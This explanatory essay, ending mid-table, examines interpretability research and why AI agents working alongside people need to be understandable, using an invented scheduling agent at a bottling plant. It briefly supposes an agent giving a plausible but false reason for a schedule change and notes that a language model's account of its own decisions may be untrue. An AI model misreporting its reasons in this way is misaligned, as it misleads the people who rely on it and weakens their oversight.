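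In *Zoom In* (2020), Chris Olah and colleagues went further and studied the connections between neurons. In an image classifier, they found a car detector that took input from neurons that detect windows in the upper part of the picture and wheels in the lower part. They called such a group of connected neurons a circuit. Researchers can test a proposed circuit by changing it and checking whether the output changes as predicted. The same approach later led to findings about the internal workings of language models.

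Such a reconstruction is meant to be faithful, but it may mean nothing to a loan applicant. The division between this community and the older one is also partly social. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe argued in *Mechanistic?* (2024) that the word "mechanistic" often indicates which group a researcher belongs to, since other language-processing researchers had been studying the insides of networks for years.

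### Explanations for what purpose?

The field's best-known critics were researchers within it. At a workshop in 2016, Zachary Lipton complained that papers claimed to make models interpretable without saying why interpretability was needed. He collected the reasons researchers gave, including trust, fairness and the discovery of causes, and found that these goals required models to have different properties.

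Lipton suggested that people ask for interpretability when the quantity a model optimises differs from what they want. The pneumonia models are an example, because they predicted deaths under the usual treatment, while doctors needed to know who could safely go home. On this view, researchers should say what the accuracy score leaves out, then test whether an explanation provides it.

Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim offered a practical response in *Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017). They distinguished three types of test, which for a loan system would look like this:

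- Loan officers do their real work with the explanations, and researchers measure the quality of their decisions.
- Volunteers do a simpler task, such as predicting the model's output for an invented applicant.
- Researchers measure a substitute property by computer, for example the number of rules in the explanation, without involving people.

Tests further down the list are cheaper but less informative. A short list of rules is a good sign only if somebody has already shown that short lists help loan officers. This list of tests gave researchers a way to state what they had tested, but most of the recent conference papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues classified still did not formally define what an explanation should achieve.

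### Explanations for whom?

In 2017, Tim Miller, Piers Howe and Liz Sonenberg wrote that explainable AI resembled "inmates running the asylum", because AI researchers were building explanations for themselves and judging them by their own intuitions. They looked at papers on a reading list for a workshop on explainable AI and found that few built on research into how people explain things.

Miller then reviewed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science for *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He found that people usually want to know why one thing happened rather than another, and are satisfied with one or two causes selected from many. When they explain something to others, they adapt the explanation to what the listener already knows. Clancey had reached a similar conclusion with MYCIN. A chart that lists the weights of 20 inputs doesn't compare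 one outcome with another, select the main causes or adapt to the listener.

Explanations for specialists are useful too, and the criticism goes too far if it implies otherwise. Researchers found the asthma error in the pneumonia model by reading its rules, and a developer who repairs a model also protects the people it affects. Miller's objection applies to papers that promise to help ordinary users but don't test their explanations on them.

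Many such papers still appear. Schwalbe and Finzel consider the turn towards evaluating explanations a milestone in the field's history, but tests with users remain uncommon. In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2023), Nauta and colleagues examined more than 300 papers introducing explanation methods at leading conferences. One in three supported the method only with selected examples, and one in five tested it with users. Suh and colleagues found a human study in 128 of the 18,254 papers they reviewed (0.7%).

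The two results differ so much partly because the researchers counted different sets of papers. Nauta and colleagues chose papers that presented a new method, while the larger collection included any paper with the right keywords, many of which may have had no reason to test anything on people. Suh and colleagues also used particular search terms to identify human studies, so they may have missed some. Even by the higher figure, which is probably fairer, four out of five new methods reached a leading conference without a test on users.

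### When an explanation does damage

Lipton and Miller feared that explanations would be useless. Martens and colleagues, whose article grew out of a research seminar in Germany in 2024, argue that explanations can also cause harm. An explanation may be unfaithful, irrelevant, incoherent or unnecessary. It may reveal private information, or leave out facts that would embarrass whoever provides it. It may also be unstable. For example, software usually estimates Shapley values from random samples, so two runs on the same applicant can produce different lists of important inputs.

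Several of their examples involve accurate explanations. A card company tells customers why it has blocked a payment, and fraudsters learn to avoid round amounts. After a crash, the manufacturer of a self-driving car truthfully blames the state of the road but does not mention that the car braked late. A company spends one cent explaining each of 100 million daily payments, including all the normal ones, for a total of a million dollars a day on explanations nobody wanted.

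Martens and colleagues invented these cases to illustrate their argument, so they aren't evidence of how often such harm occurs. The faults on the list are also hard to fix, because fixing one can cause another. For example, a bank that cuts a list of 100 inputs down to one reason makes the explanation relevant, but it has to decide which 99 to leave out.

Martens and colleagues still regard explanations as vital. They object that people who receive an explanation currently have to judge its quality themselves, which a loan applicant cannot do without access to the model. They therefore support proposals that would require developers to tell regulators in advance what harm their explanations might cause.

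## Why would an AI co-worker have to be understandable?

A loan applicant usually needs an explanation of just one output from an AI system, but someone who shares a job with an AI agent sees new outputs all day, many of which affect what that person should do next. Several groups of researchers have argued that people cannot work well with an AI system in this way unless they understand it. They developed most of the argument before today's AI agents existed, while studying autopilots, robots and military software.

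### From tools to co-workers

The American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider described a partnership between people and computers in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), long before anyone could build one. Most earlier machines merely extended the operator's arm or eye, while the operator supplied the initiative and direction. In some newer systems the relationship had reversed, because engineers had automated everything they could and left people to do the rest. Licklider considered neither arrangement a partnership. He used "symbiosis" to mean a person and a computer with different abilities working together on a problem while its solution was still taking shape.

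Licklider's main evidence was a study of himself. In the spring and summer of 1957 he recorded how he spent his working hours, and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went to preparing to think. He once spent several hours making the results of six experiments comparable, then needed only a few seconds to see what they showed. He admitted that one person was an inadequate sample, but he had identified work that a computer could do if it could respond while he was thinking.

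The computers of 1960 calculated quickly, but they were too expensive to reserve for one person, and getting an answer could take days. "Man-Computer Symbiosis", published that year, gives the example of a commander who formulates a problem today, spends tomorrow with a programmer and waits until next week for 47 seconds of calculation. By the time he gets the result, a 20-foot sheet of numbers, the battle is over. The paper argues that people would need a much closer connection to a computer to think with it as they do with "a colleague whose competence supplements your own".

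Licklider also noticed that people gave computers instructions for every step, but gave colleagues a goal and a way to tell when the work was done. AI agents now accept goals too, so their users let them choose the steps and no longer know each one in advance.

In Licklider's partnership, the person set the goals and judged the results, while the computer did mostly clerical work. He expected the partnership to be temporary because machines might eventually outdo people at most kinds of thinking. Relying on an Air Force study, he estimated that people would have about 15 years to benefit from the partnership before that happened, but added that it might be 10 or 500.

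*Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models*, a chapter of a 2022 report on military AI by a committee of the US National Academies, later distinguished tools from teammates. An infantry soldier may rely heavily on a gun, a helmet or a map, but none of these is a teammate. An AI system can be part of a team only if it acts with some autonomy and its work and the other members' work depend on each other.

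*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes two kinds of dependence between people and robots. In a hard dependency, one partner cannot do the task alone, as when a robot that can lift at most 50 pounds needs help with a heavier box. A soft dependency is an opportunity to do the task better together, as when one partner mentions that it has started to rain. Johnson and colleagues believe that great teams often differ from good ones in how they handle soft dependencies, but they do not measure this.

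Interdependence adds work to a task. *No AI Is an Island* (Johnson and Vera, 2019) uses the psychologist Herbert Clark's comparison between playing a piece of music solo and playing it as a duet. The notes may be the same, but duet players also have to stay together.

### What partners have to share

*Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004), the best-known article on machines as teammates, describes what this extra work involves. It starts with human teams and identifies four requirements for working together. The partners must agree to cooperate, be able to predict each other's actions, be able to redirect each other, and maintain common ground.

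The agreement, called the Basic Compact, is usually unspoken. It includes a duty to warn the others before dropping out. Drivers have a similar agreement to follow the rules of the road. Someone rushing a passenger to hospital may turn on the hazard lights to warn other drivers that the car's movements are no longer predictable.

Common ground requires more than shared information. In *Common Ground*, Clark (2025) gives the example of Ken and Maggy, who agree to meet at the British Museum at noon. If each only expected to be there, neither would have a reason to count on the other. Each also has to believe that the other expects to be there, that the other believes they both expect to be there, and so on. Writing out just the first four levels for two people takes 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 30 statements, too many for anyone to check before meeting.

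The philosopher David Lewis proposed a solution that people could use. Ken and Maggy need only a shared basis, in this case their conversation that morning. Both know that the conversation took place, and each can tell from it that the other knows this too and where they will meet.

People who share a screen do not necessarily know what the others have noticed. Klein and colleagues watched an army exercise in which an important event appeared on a large shared display. The brigade commander still telephoned a member of his staff about it, because he could not tell whether that person had noticed the change. Similarly, when an AI agent updates a shared calendar, its human partner may still be working from the old plan.

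### Ten challenges and three requirements

Klein and colleagues derived ten challenges for designers from their four requirements. Ten years later, Johnson and colleagues connected most of these challenges with three properties that a person and a machine each need. The table uses their grouping.

| Challenge | What an agent would have to do | Related property |
|---|---|---|
| Basic Compact | Commit to the joint goals, and signal when it cannot continue | Predictability |
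| Adequate models | Keep track of what its partners intend and whether they are in difficulty | Predictability |
| Predictability | Act in ways its partners can foresee, and foresee what they will do | Predictability |
| Directability | Change its behaviour when a partner asks | Directability |
| Revealing status and intentions | Show what it is doing and what it will do next | Observability |
| Interpreting signals | Notice and correctly interpret its partners' signals | Observability |
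| Goal negotiation | Help revise the goals when the situation changes | Directability |
| Collaboration | Keep every plan open to revision by its partners | Applies throughout |
| Attention management | Point out important changes without flooding its partners with messages | Observability |
| Cost control | Keep the effort of coordination low | Not directly covered |

Observability means that partners can see the relevant parts of each other's status and knowledge of the task, the team and the surroundings. Predictability means that each partner's actions are regular enough for the other to plan around them. Directability means that each can influence what the other does through commands, suggestions or timely warnings. Johnson and colleagues want designers to provide enough of each property for the task and no more, since too much information can be as harmful as too little.

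Johnson and Vera illustrate the three properties with the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner. The original model moved at random until it bumped into something. A later one maps the home, shows the owner which areas are clean (observability) and how long the job will take (predictability), and lets the owner schedule when it runs (directability). These functions became possible because engineers had replaced random movement with a planned route. The example supports Johnson and Vera's view that designers cannot make a finished system a teammate just by adding a screen.

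### The argument in steps

The case for understandable AI co-workers has three steps:

1. AI systems will do work that is interdependent with people's work.
2. Interdependent work requires partners to predict, correct and redirect each other.
3. If the AI system is an opaque learned model, people can do this only if the system makes its aims, state and reasons understandable.

If all three are true, an AI co-worker built on an opaque model has to be understandable to the people who work with it.

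Johnson and Vera support the first step, a forecast, by arguing that engineers who try to eliminate people usually end up with a system that needs them. An airliner can fly most of its route automatically, but in 2019 pilots still handled the take-off, talked to air traffic control and decided whether an automatic landing was appropriate. Another of their examples is now out of date. They pointed out that Tesla was already selling cars that assist a driver, while Google's driverless cars were not yet a commercial product. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, has since carried paying passengers with nobody at the wheel.

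Some tasks therefore stop being joint work. But the argument requires only that much important work remain joint for a long time. This seems likely wherever people set the goals, have information that the system lacks, or have to approve the result.

The second step rests on studies of human teams and on experience with automation in aircraft. Klein and colleagues describe what can happen when ice forms on an aircraft's wings and one wing produces less lift than the other. The autopilot compensates, but the crew can't see that it is doing so. When it can no longer correct the imbalance, the pilots have to take over an aircraft that is already hard to control, perhaps too late. The autopilot worked well until then, but the pilots could neither predict the handover nor act earlier to prevent it. Klein and colleagues say this general problem has contributed to several aviation incidents and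 accidents.

The National Academies committee reached a similar conclusion about AI, which it presents as its judgement rather than an experimental result. It expects teams of people and AI to do better than either alone only if people can understand and predict the system's behaviour, trust it to the right degree, make accurate decisions based on its output, and control it in time. How much people need to predict also depends on the task. They need to predict less about an agent that translates documents overnight than about one that changes their plans during the day.

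Two observations support the third step. People often predict a colleague by imagining what they would do in the colleague's place, but Klein and colleagues warn that this rarely works with machines. Experience is also a less reliable guide when the system keeps changing, because a user who has learned where last month's version fails may be wrong about this month's. In the transparency chapter of *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), the National Academies committee expects people to have trouble keeping an accurate mental model of a system that continues to learn.

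Even systems that engineers programmed by hand have confused skilled operators. The most advanced automation in airliners often left pilots wondering what it was doing, why, and what it would do next. In a field study that Johnson and colleagues cite, Stubbs, Hinds and Wettergreen (2007) observed scientists working with a robot in a desert. The scientists could not watch the robot carry out commands, and they had trouble understanding why it had made certain decisions. A large neural network is probably harder to follow than either system.

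### A change of plan

An invented case shows how a stated reason can help. A maintenance planner at a bottling plant works with a scheduling agent that assigns technicians, parts and times to each repair. The agent has scheduled a pump bearing replacement for 8 a.m. on Wednesday, so the planner has hired a crane and warned the production manager that the line will stop for six hours. On Tuesday afternoon, the agent moves the job to Friday and puts a conveyor inspection in its place.

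First suppose that the agent sends only the new date. The planner can think of several causes, and each calls for a different response:

| Possible cause | Sensible response |
|---|---|
| The bearing will not arrive until Thursday | Accept the change and rebook the crane |
| Wednesday's technician is ill | Keep Wednesday and hire a contractor |
| The pump now seems unlikely to fail this week | Accept the change if the pump's readings are reliable |

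If she accepts the change without knowing the cause, she may leave a failing pump in service. If she overrules it, she may stop the line for a repair that nobody can do because there is no bearing. She can also telephone the stores, the workshop and the control room, but then she spends an hour reconstructing what the agent's software could have recorded.

Now suppose the agent's message also includes a reason. The pump's vibration fell from 7 to 2 millimetres per second on Tuesday morning, which reduced the estimated risk of failure before Friday from 12% to 1%. The agent adds that the job will move back to Wednesday if the vibration rises above 4.

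The planner knows that a technician replaced the vibration sensor that morning and has not yet calibrated it. She tells the agent to ignore the new readings. It recalculates the risk from Monday's data and moves the repair back to Wednesday.

The agent's calculation was sensible given its data. Suppose a failure would cost $50,000 and waiting until Friday saves $2,000 in overtime. Waiting is worthwhile if it adds a 1% risk of failure, an expected loss of $500, but not if it adds a 12% risk, an expected loss of $6,000. The sensor reading was wrong, and only the planner had the information to notice. She had known about the sensor since the morning, but she had no cause to connect it with the schedule until she saw the agent's reason.

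Knowing the reason also let her give an instruction that dealt with the faulty reading. Otherwise, she could only have forced the job back to Wednesday. The agent would still have used the reading and might have postponed other work on the same pump.

All of this assumes that the message gives the real reason for the change. A plausible but false reason, such as a late bearing, could have led her to accept the wrong plan more confidently than the date alone would have.

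### What she could have managed without the reason

The third step is the most open to doubt because it makes understanding the only means of prediction and control. Klein and colleagues describe another means, policies, which are limits that people set on an agent's behaviour and can change without rewriting its code. The planner could have ruled that no job may move within 48 hours of its start without her approval. This rule would have protected Wednesday's repair without any explanation.

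It would also have blocked the change if the bearing really had been late. The planner would then have received a request to move the job and needed to know the cause to decide whether to approve it. Policies work best when the right limit is the same whatever the agent's reasons, as with a ban on switching off a safety alarm.

The Roomba raises a similar doubt. Its owner can see its progress, predict when it will finish and change its schedule without learning why it cleans the kitchen first. Johnson and Vera also consider dogs much more capable teammates than the most advanced technology in use in 2019, and a dog cannot explain anything in words. Its handler learns to read its signals by working with it for a long time. Evidently people can work closely with a partner that never gives reasons, at least if its task is fairly constant and its behaviour is easy to read. Critics could add that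 a good enough track record might make reasons unnecessary even for harder tasks.

People sometimes have to act before they have time to consider an AI's reasons. The National Academies committee distinguishes explanation, which gives the reasons for something a system has already done, from display transparency, which shows what the system is doing now. In fast military operations, the committee expects people to base their decisions mainly on the display, and explanations to help mostly by improving users' mental models for next time. The planner had an afternoon to consider the change, but a pilot whose autopilot is about to reach its limit needs a clear warning and can study the reasons after landing.

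In *Explanation in Human-Agent Teamwork*, Harbers, Bradshaw and colleagues argue that explanations should help people coordinate with software agents. They reason that people can adapt more easily to an agent's plans if they know them, and will trust an agent more, and so use its information, if they know why it acts as it does. But they also observe that exchanging updates is enough when team members already know how the others behave. In their experiment, explanations did not always improve the team's performance.

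The third step is easier to defend in a narrower form. People who work with an opaque agent need to know its current aims and state, but they need its reasons only when it does something unexpected and the right response depends on why. In the bottling plant, routine bookings need no explanation, but the change of date does. Such cases will probably become more common as an agent takes on more varied work, because its partners can rely less on habit to interpret what it does.

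### Answering for the result

The planner may need the reason even if it would not improve her decision. Suppose she accepts the new date and the pump fails on Thursday. The plant manager will ask her why she let the repair wait. If she can only say that the agent moved it, she is in much the same position as the loan officer who could only apologise to his customer.

According to the National Academies committee, researchers on human-AI teams generally accept that a person should be in charge, partly because people are legally and morally responsible for their actions. The committee also cites Boardman and Butcher (2019), who worked with a NATO group on what makes human control meaningful. They concluded that the person needs:

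- freedom to choose
- the ability to influence the system's behaviour
- enough time to do so
- sufficient understanding of the situation
- the ability to predict what the system will do and how its surroundings will affect it

A planner who receives a new date on Tuesday afternoon has the time and authority to reject it. But her approval would be a formality, because she doesn't know that the repair now depends on a sensor reading. Without knowing that, she doesn't understand the situation well enough to judge the new date or predict whether the agent will postpone the job again on Thursday.

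This argument for understanding the agent holds even if the agent makes no more mistakes than the planner. However, it supports a weaker demand than joint work does. An accurate record of the agent's reasons may be enough for the planner to answer to her manager, even if she reads it only after the event. To prevent the failure, she needs the reasons while she can still change the plan. An organisation could also make someone else responsible, such as the agent's supplier, but that person would then need the record.

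### Learning from a partner

People who work together for months also teach each other. The British AI researcher Donald Michie included teaching in his 1988 classification of machine-learning systems, which *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain* (Baskar, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2023) summarises. A weak system only has to improve its own performance with data. A strong one must also express what it has learned in a form people can understand. An ultra-strong system must teach people well enough to improve their performance too.

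A scheduling agent might find in the plant's records that bearings wear out sooner on pumps that workers clean with hot water. A weak system would only schedule earlier repairs for those pumps. If the agent also reported the pattern, the planner could change the cleaning method and avoid some repairs. She could also object that the oldest pumps are the ones that need hot water, so cleaning may not be the cause. Baskar and colleagues note that an earlier study found some machine explanations harmful to the people who received them, so an explanation people can follow doesn't necessarily teach them anything useful.

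Michie's classification covers only communication from the machine to the person. Baskar and colleagues argue that the machine should also be able to use what a person explains, and they describe a test for intelligibility in both directions. Under their test, an explanation is intelligible to its recipient if the recipient confirms it, refutes it, or performs better because of it. Applying these three conditions to both the machine's explanations and the person's gives six axioms. Intelligibility is two-way if at least one condition holds in each direction.

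A program that looked for signs of Covid-19 in chest X-rays provides an example of refutation. It classified one image as "not Covid", partly because it found a low probability of air-space opacification, meaning cloudy areas in the lungs. A senior radiologist replied that the explanation failed to mention a cloudy area in the upper right lung that was consistent with Covid. Although the radiologist considered the explanation wrong, it counted as intelligible because the radiologist understood it well enough to identify what was missing. Without the explanation, the radiologist would have had much less to correct.

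Baskar and colleagues turn the idea into a protocol, a set of rules for exchanging messages. Each message contains a prediction and an explanation, and the recipient can ratify, refute, revise or reject it, or end the session. The protocol assumes that both sides agree on when two explanations count as the same, which is fairly easy to define for formal logic but much harder for ordinary language. The underlying test is also imperfect, because a person can refute an explanation they have misunderstood, and a machine that performs better after a correction may have improved for some other reason.

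Even so, the test shows that an AI co-worker must also be able to act on what people tell it, a requirement that is easy to miss in the bottling plant. The planner's message about the sensor was useful only because the agent could act on it. If its software had accepted only dates, she could have understood the agent perfectly and still been unable to correct the cause of its mistake.

In 2004 Klein and colleagues thought that few agents could really understand their operators' signals. They imagined that future agents might join a team as a young child or a novice does, taking instructions literally and missing much of what goes on. Language models have made it far easier to instruct an agent in ordinary words, but the planner still has to find out whether the agent has interpreted her instructions correctly.

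People handle this problem through what Clark calls grounding. In one conversation he quotes, a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. Unsure of what she heard, she repeats "Have a car?" and answers only after he confirms it. An agent could similarly reply that it will ignore the pump's vibration sensor until a technician has calibrated it, and that the repair is again scheduled for Wednesday. If it had stopped using every sensor in the plant, the planner would learn this from the reply at once.

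Clark doubts that people and chatbots can build much common ground from shared experience, because chatbots have no personal history. An agent that stores a record of earlier work with the same planner can probably build more, but it can use only what somebody has entered or what its software has detected. The scheduling agent had no record of the new sensor, and perhaps none of the crane.

The agent should also use what it knows about its partner to decide which changes to report. Designers often use a fixed threshold, such as an alert for any job that moves by more than a day. Klein and colleagues warn that thresholds that ignore the situation usually produce too many alerts or too few. An agent with access to the crane booking could report the pump's new date immediately and leave a dozen harmless changes for the end of the day.

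## Is AI a colleague at all, and would a good track record be enough?

The planner at the bottling plant needed to know the scheduling agent's reason because she shared a job with it. Some critics reply that nobody can share a job with software, and that calling it a colleague does harm. Others accept the partnership but doubt that she needs reasons. They would have her check how often the agent has been right, or they point out that her human colleagues can't fully explain their decisions either. Another, more practical difficulty is that AI agents can produce more work than their human partners have time to read.

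### Tool or teammate?

In 2007 Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass, who studied how people respond to computers and robots, argued that robots might well fail as teammates because they lacked humanlike mental models and a sense of self, so people might find them untrustworthy and reject them. A year later, Groom's *What's the Best Role for a Robot?* listed the requirements for teammates found in research on human teams. Teammates must share a goal and a mental model, put the group's needs before their own, welcome depending on each other, know and fulfil their roles, and trust one another. A search-and-rescue robot might drive into a burning space and stay there until the fire destroys it. Rescuers who expected it to try to get out, as a person would, could feel betrayed.

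Groom considered conversation the most basic requirement, because without it people could never be sure that they and the robot had the same goal. In 2008 no robot came close to holding a real conversation, but language models have since weakened this part of the argument. Groom also allowed that a robot might do without a true mental model if another system served the same purpose and looked like one to people.

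In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman (2020) asks designers to stop portraying AI systems as autonomous teammates and to describe them as powerful, tool-like appliances. He thinks the teammate image encourages designers to imitate people instead of making use of what computers do differently. It can also blur responsibility. If a plant manager says that the planner and the AI agent decided together to postpone a repair, part of the blame falls on something that nobody can question or discipline. The "supertools" Shneiderman proposes may be highly automated, but the user previews an action, starts it and manages its execution.

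McCarthy (2024) reviews this dispute in *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* and quotes another critic, Sarkar, who observes that nobody speaks of "carpenter-hammer collaboration". McCarthy also reports two of the usual replies. The first is that a teammate to humans does not have to be human, and that the tool camp tends to confuse the two ideas. The second is that the tool camp's favourite examples, such as digital cameras and satellite navigation, involve much simpler work than the tasks for which researchers proposed AI teammates.

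Several researchers defended their positions in *Tools or Teammates?*, an online discussion that McCarthy started in 2023. Nancy Cooke, who studies teams, defined a teammate as a member of an interdependent group whose members have different roles and work towards a common goal. A search dog qualifies by this definition, and she suggested thinking of machine teammates as members of another species. She added that calling a machine a teammate does not put it in control.

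Michael Rayo, who designs systems for joint work, would rather call AI neither a teammate nor a tool. He considers "tool" dangerous too, because it hides how software that draws conclusions influences its users' thinking. He prefers to speak of joint activity, but his minimum requirements for a machine are still the ones Klein and colleagues set out in 2004, including common ground, predictability and directability.

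People may treat machines as teammates whatever researchers call them. In *Can computers be teammates?* (1996), Nass and two colleagues had 56 people work with a computer. Those who believed their result depended on the computer's performance as well as their own felt more similar to it and followed its suggestions more often. Eleven years later, Nass warned that robots might not deserve to be accepted as teammates. McCarthy takes people's readiness to accept them as a reason to give AI systems team skills, but it could equally be a reason to avoid encouraging the illusion that they are teammates.

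A source's identity can influence even experts' judgement. In *The need to move away from agential-AI*, Cabitza, Campagner and Simone (2021) showed more than 70 clinicians three electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. Each came with two wrong diagnoses, which the researchers randomly attributed, one to a senior cardiologist and the other to an AI system with an accuracy of 96 to 97%. The clinicians endorsed one of the two diagnoses 70% of the time, and 57% of these endorsements went to the one attributed to the cardiologist. Cabitza and colleagues conclude that designers should stop presenting AI as an agent with opinions and instead build it into the tools of a group of experts. But their experiment compared an AI system with a person, so it did not test whether clinicians would have judged better had the same system been called a tool.

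The argument for understandable co-workers depends on interdependence, and it still holds if the planner calls her agent a tool. She would still need to know that the new date is based on a sensor reading. Shneiderman accepts this. He wants devices that people can predict and control, and he told Communications of the ACM in 2018 that AI "must be explainable to people". The review *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) calls his position a refutation of Licklider's "colleague", but Licklider also left the goals and the final judgement to the person.

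The objection is stronger as a warning about responsibility. A company that introduces an "AI teammate" should name the person who answers for the AI's work, even if the AI fits Cooke's definition.

### Does anyone need the reason if the system works?

The philosopher Alex John London compares opaque AI systems with medicines. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), he points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and have used lithium for decades to stabilise mood although its mechanism is still uncertain. They rely on evidence that these drugs help patients. London argues that if a demand for explainable AI makes systems less accurate, it could harm the people it is meant to protect.

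Understanding can also mislead, and a count of deaths can be more reliable than a convincing account of why a treatment should work. In the 1980s doctors knew that irregular heartbeats after a heart attack predicted sudden death, and they had drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. Giving these drugs to survivors seemed an obvious way to save lives. A large American trial tested the idea, and in 1989 its organisers stopped giving two of the drugs because more patients died on them than on a placebo.

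Geoffrey Hinton, who helped develop the network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012, told *Wired* in 2018 that regulators should judge AI systems by their performance, and that it would be "a complete disaster" if they insisted on explanations of how the systems work. Two years later he asked people to imagine choosing between a human surgeon who cures 80% of patients and an AI surgeon that cures 90% but cannot explain how it works, and whether they would want the AI surgeon to be illegal. The philosopher Maya Krishnan reaches a similar position in *Against Interpretability* (2020) by asking what people want interpretability for. If they want to prevent discrimination, for example, they can often test for it directly.

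Hinton's comparison is persuasive for a patient choosing a surgeon, because the patient hands over the whole task and is unconscious while the surgeon does it. But the anaesthetist has to know during the operation if the surgeon is about to do something that will cause heavy bleeding, and can't learn that from a 90% cure rate.

A clean track record also can't rule out a low rate of serious mistakes. Suppose the scheduling agent has arranged 300 repairs without a serious mistake. If it made serious mistakes 1% of the time, the probability of such a run would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so a rate above 1% is unlikely. But at a rate of 0.5%, the probability would be about 22%. As a rule of thumb, n successes and no failures put the failure rate below about 3/n with 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the plant would need about 30,000 repairs without a serious mistake.

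This calculation assumes that future repairs resemble past ones and that the agent stays the same. An aspirin tablet made this year has the same active ingredient as one made in 1960, whereas a supplier may replace the model behind an agent several times a year. Conditions change too, and the 300 earlier repairs may not have included one with a new, uncalibrated sensor.

The game-playing program OpenAI Five is an early example of an AI whose record in an all-machine team did not carry over to teams that included people. *Improving Teamwork Competencies in Human-Machine Teams* (Stowers, Brady and colleagues, 2021) reports that the program's five neural networks coordinated well enough to beat a team of champions at the video game Dota 2, but did worse when some of their teammates were people. The paper cites later research that attributes such failures to training only with other machines.

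*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examined a software company whose developers were adopting AI coding tools, including agents. In earlier controlled experiments, such tools had helped programmers finish isolated tasks 21 to 56% faster, and new models released during the study did much better on benchmarks. These tests did not establish how the tools would affect work on the company's own code. After developers began using the tools, they submitted about 44% more changes to collections of code started since 2022. They submitted about 12% more to older collections, an increase too small to rule out chance. The newer code also used more modern technology, so the cause of the difference is uncertain. The study measured output rather than misbehaviour, but the company had to use the tools to learn even their effect on output.

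A good record may also make people less careful. *A Human-Centred Process Model for Explainable AI* (Baber, McCormick and Apperly, 2022) describes an experiment in which people managed road traffic with suggestions from a computer that was sometimes wrong. Participants often treated its answer as something to confirm. Baber and colleagues consider this a particular problem when a system is right more than about 80% of the time but not always, because users must then examine each suggestion closely, which would be unnecessary with a perfect system and not worthwhile with a poor one.

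None of this refutes London, whose standard is demanding. Drugs are accepted after trials of the treatment itself, in patients like those who will receive it. The pneumonia network had only a good score on old records. A trial that used it to decide who went home might have exposed the danger to asthmatic patients, but only by seriously harming some of them. Understanding how a treatment works doesn't replace trials either. Aspirin had been used for decades before studies in the early 1980s linked it, in children with flu or chickenpox, to Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness. Scientists already knew how aspirin relieved pain, but they discovered the risk by comparing sick and healthy children.

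*XAI* (Gunning, Stefik and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes explaining a decision from explaining a system's competence, including its blind spots. An explanation of competence is useful because it adds to a success rate without giving a reason for every decision. If the planner knew that the agent had never handled a newly replaced sensor, she would know that its record no longer applied after a replacement.

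### Can people explain themselves?

Human colleagues also give reasons, and psychologists have good evidence that these reasons can be wrong. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected much of it in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one experiment, they asked 52 shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers preferred the one on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the researchers asked whether it could have played a part, almost all of them said no.

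In another experiment, students memorised pairs of words. Some of the lists included "ocean" and "moon", which the researchers expected to make students think of Tide when asked to name a detergent. On average across the word pairs tested, such cues doubled the share of students who gave the expected answer, from 10% to 20%. Students who named Tide explained that it was the best-known brand, their mothers used it or they liked the box. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often have no direct access to the causes of their behaviour. To explain a choice, they look for a plausible cause, much as an outside observer would.

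In 2017 Peter Norvig, then head of research at Google, applied this point to AI. As Baber and colleagues paraphrase him, it is ironic to expect explanations from computers when humans can be poor at giving them. Ernest Davis of New York University observed in Communications of the ACM that people who recognise a cat may mention its pointy ears and tail, but this doesn't explain how they recognised it.

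In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), John Zerilli and three colleagues suspect a double standard in the explanations people demand from AI and from humans. A judge is expected to give her reasons, but not to describe the activity in her brain. The four think automated systems should meet a similar standard of explanation, and they object to demands for far more detail than any human could provide.

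The experiments are also limited because Nisbett and Wilson chose influences that people would not suspect. They accepted that people can report a cause correctly when it is noticeable and plausible. A technician who reschedules a repair because the bearing has not arrived can normally give that reason, and the planner mostly needs reasons of this kind from a colleague.

Besides explaining their thinking, people share a background and can be held accountable. The planner has been tired, hurried and distracted herself, so she can guess how a technician will fail on a Friday night, but not how a neural network will fail. If a technician says that the bearing is late, the stores can check, and the technician will lose credibility or even a job if it is a lie.

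Finally, people can dispute an explanation and correct it. Baber and colleagues describe explanation between people as a negotiation. One person draws attention to certain facts and says why they matter. The other may reply that the facts are wrong or that something else matters more, or may ask what would follow if one fact were different. In their view, most explainable AI systems give the user no way to challenge an explanation. By this test, the scheduling agent did rather well when it dropped the sensor's readings and recalculated.

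In some respects, it is fair to ask more of software than of people. The plant can rerun the agent with one reading removed and compare the two schedules, which nobody can do with a technician's decision. A single model may also make the same mistake in hundreds of plants at once, while a technician's bad habit affects only one. But a language model's account of its own decision may be no truer than the shoppers' account of the stockings, so asking for reasons in words is not enough to meet the higher standard.

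### When there is too much to read

The planner had time to consider the reason for one changed date. If the agent changed 200 dates a day, she could not consider every reason, however clear each one was. Software developers already have this problem, and a study by He and colleagues measured it.

The researchers studied a medium-sized company that sells software to other businesses. Its developers submit each change to the code as a pull request, which a colleague normally reviews before it becomes part of the product. In June 2025 the chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of completed pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

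The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, when the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI. The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but there were only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The typical pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61.

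| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
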